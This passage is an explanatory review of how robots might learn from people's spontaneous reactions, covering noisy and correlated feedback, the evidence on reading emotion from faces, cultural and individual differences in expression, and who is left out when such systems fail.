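Stiber and colleagues call a reaction "noisy" if it doesn't help with the problem at hand, either because its meaning is unclear or because something else caused it. They add that what counts as noise depends on the problem. A customer's fear that the cup is about to fall is a false alarm for a system that detects errors, but useful to one that estimates trust. A thumbs-up doesn't help a system find errors, but it does help one learn preferences.

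This is a good argument for keeping reactions that an error detector would throw away. It works less well for remarks unrelated to the robot. The coders' example of an irrelevant sentence is "Happy Birthday", and only about half of the sentences they scored concerned the robot or its task. A robot might use the other sentences to judge whether people are busy talking, but those sentences carry almost no information about how well it makes coffee. A thumbs-up also has to be about the robot before the robot can learn a preference from it, so asking a different question doesn't remove the need to work out what a reaction is about.

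The researchers propose several remedies but didn't test them, because the system in the hallway only recorded people and never acted on their reactions. One is software that interprets the scene to identify what prompted each reaction. Such software is needed because the robot, companions, passers-by and phones all prompted smiles and talk. But identifying the cause is hard. The researchers had difficulty telling which reactions the robot had caused even with recordings they could replay, and a robot would have to decide during the interaction.

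Gaze and posture should help the robot tell whether a smile is about it, because passers-by prompted people to look away and the robot's actions prompted them to lean in. But people leaned in about as often during errors as in whole interactions without errors, so the robot needs other evidence, such as a grimace or a remark, to judge whether the customer is pleased.

Another proposal is to give more weight to reactions that several people share. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, provide some support for this. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. In the United States, one person's recording captured only 14.5% of the variation in expression that helped to predict how viewers felt on average. If v is the share that one recording captures, N separate recordings capture

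N · v / [1 + (N − 1) · v],

which comes to 40% for four people.

That formula assumes that people react independently, but friends standing together don't. In an invented example, four friends laugh as the arm puts down a cup. The odds that the robot has made an error start at 1 to 4, and each person is twice as likely to laugh if there was an error. Four independent laughs would multiply the odds by 16, raising the probability of an error to 80%. If one person laughed and the others joined in, the odds should only double, raising the probability to 33%.

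A shared reaction can mislead even when everyone is watching the robot. During one visit, a customer said, "I'm just waiting for it to just pick it up and like drop it." If the whole group had laughed at this while the arm was handling the capsule correctly, their gaze and shared laughter would have suggested an error, and only the words would have shown that the error was imagined.

### What a face reveals about a feeling

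A robot might try to avoid some of these problems by first identifying the person's emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for this approach and found it weak. They distinguish reliability (how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face) from specificity (how rarely people make that face when they don't feel the emotion). Someone who scowls may be angry, confused or concentrating.

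They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. The analysis couldn't assess specificity, because most studies don't report how often the face appeared without the emotion. This is a serious gap for a robot that has to infer emotion from a face. Suppose a customer is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 19% of those moments. If she also scowls during 2% of other moments, there is a 33% chance that she is angry when she scowls. If she scowls during 10% of them, the chance is only 9%.

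Even actors don't make the same face every time they portray an emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs* (2021), actors posed in response to detailed scenarios, and their faces were moderately reliable and specific for only 3 of 13 emotions. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

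*Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply in the same journal issue as the review, objects to framing the debate around six basic emotions and proposes a richer map of feelings and expressions. Cowen and colleagues later applied this approach to their webcam recordings and found that at least 12 kinds of experience could be told apart from people's faces. Predictions based on the average of many people's expressions correlated with average reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With one person's expression, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, so people who are waiting for coffee may be harder to read.

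The two sides disagree about how much facial expressions reveal in general, but both sides' results show that one person's face on one occasion is weak evidence of what they feel. That shared finding is the most important one for a household robot. Even correctly recognizing an emotion does not identify its cause, as with the player who lost a life.

### Differences between people and cultures

People vary greatly in how much they show. In the dance study, coders counted an average of about 32 responses per person, but one person produced about 78 and three produced hardly any, even when they noticed mistakes. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again during a demonstration, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

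Culture adds to this variation. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely shared across cultures but differ in intensity and in how people control them. In one experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was present, the Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. Studies of Olympic athletes suggest that first reactions are similar across cultures and that people begin to control their expressions a few seconds later. The start of a reaction may therefore be easier to compare across cultures than the rest. It is uncertain whether people would mask their feelings in front of a robot as they do in front of a high-status experimenter.

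If the difference is only one of intensity, a simple correction may help. Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on Americans predicted Japanese viewers' feelings poorly, and the reverse, until they adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to express themselves. They subtracted the average intensity and divided by the standard deviation:

adjusted intensity = (observed intensity − average) / standard deviation.

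A household robot could do the same for each person, which would be better than guessing from nationality. Suppose a lowered brow has an intensity of 3. For someone whose brow averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted value is 0.5, which is unremarkable. For someone who averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 4, and the robot should take notice. But the correction can't recover a grimace that someone has replaced with a smile. It also subtracts constant displeasure, so a person who dislikes everything the robot does may look neutral.

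How a robot interprets expressions also depends on who labels its training data. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings. People in all six countries studied gave 12 of them the same meaning and another nine nearly the same meaning. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) notes that a broad smile, which Western viewers often associate with competence, may suggest naivety or incompetence in Eastern cultures. Some labels in the webcam study came from Americans judging faces from every country, including Japan. A robot trained on such labels could learn the raters' misreadings along with their correct judgements.

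### Who bears the errors

Systems that learn from reactions will tend to miss feedback from people who show little. If two people share a kitchen and only one of them grimaces when annoyed, the robot will mostly adapt to that person. However, more of that person's unrelated frowns will also look like complaints. For example, the detector of dropped boxes raised the most false alarms for the people who reacted most strongly.

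Some people's faces and gaze also differ in ways that a short calibration may not handle. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and facial paralysis can prevent a smile on one side. Many autistic people use eye contact differently, and a blind person may face away from the robot while listening closely to it. A robot that relied on gaze might classify such people as inattentive and discard their reactions. The coffee study can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers couldn't collect biographical information about the customers.

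Researchers sometimes exclude people whose data their equipment can't process. Parreira and colleagues dropped 5 of their 30 participants because of technical problems or poor data, including two whose large earrings disturbed the images from the neck-worn camera. This is reasonable when comparing sensors, but the published accuracy doesn't cover people for whom the device failed. Face-coding software also performs worse outside ideal conditions. Barrett and colleagues report that it agreed with experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Newer software is probably better, but poor light and a hand in front of the mouth still hide information.

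Language can exclude people too. Nine of the 39 coffee interactions included speech in languages other than English. The researchers could transcribe the Chinese in seven of them, but they used only the English part of the eighth and had to leave out the audio of the ninth. Any explanation those two customers gave in their own language of what had gone wrong with the coffee was lost. A robot could offer "good" and "bad" buttons marked with symbols instead of words, so that customers could report a problem whatever language they spoke and however little their faces moved.
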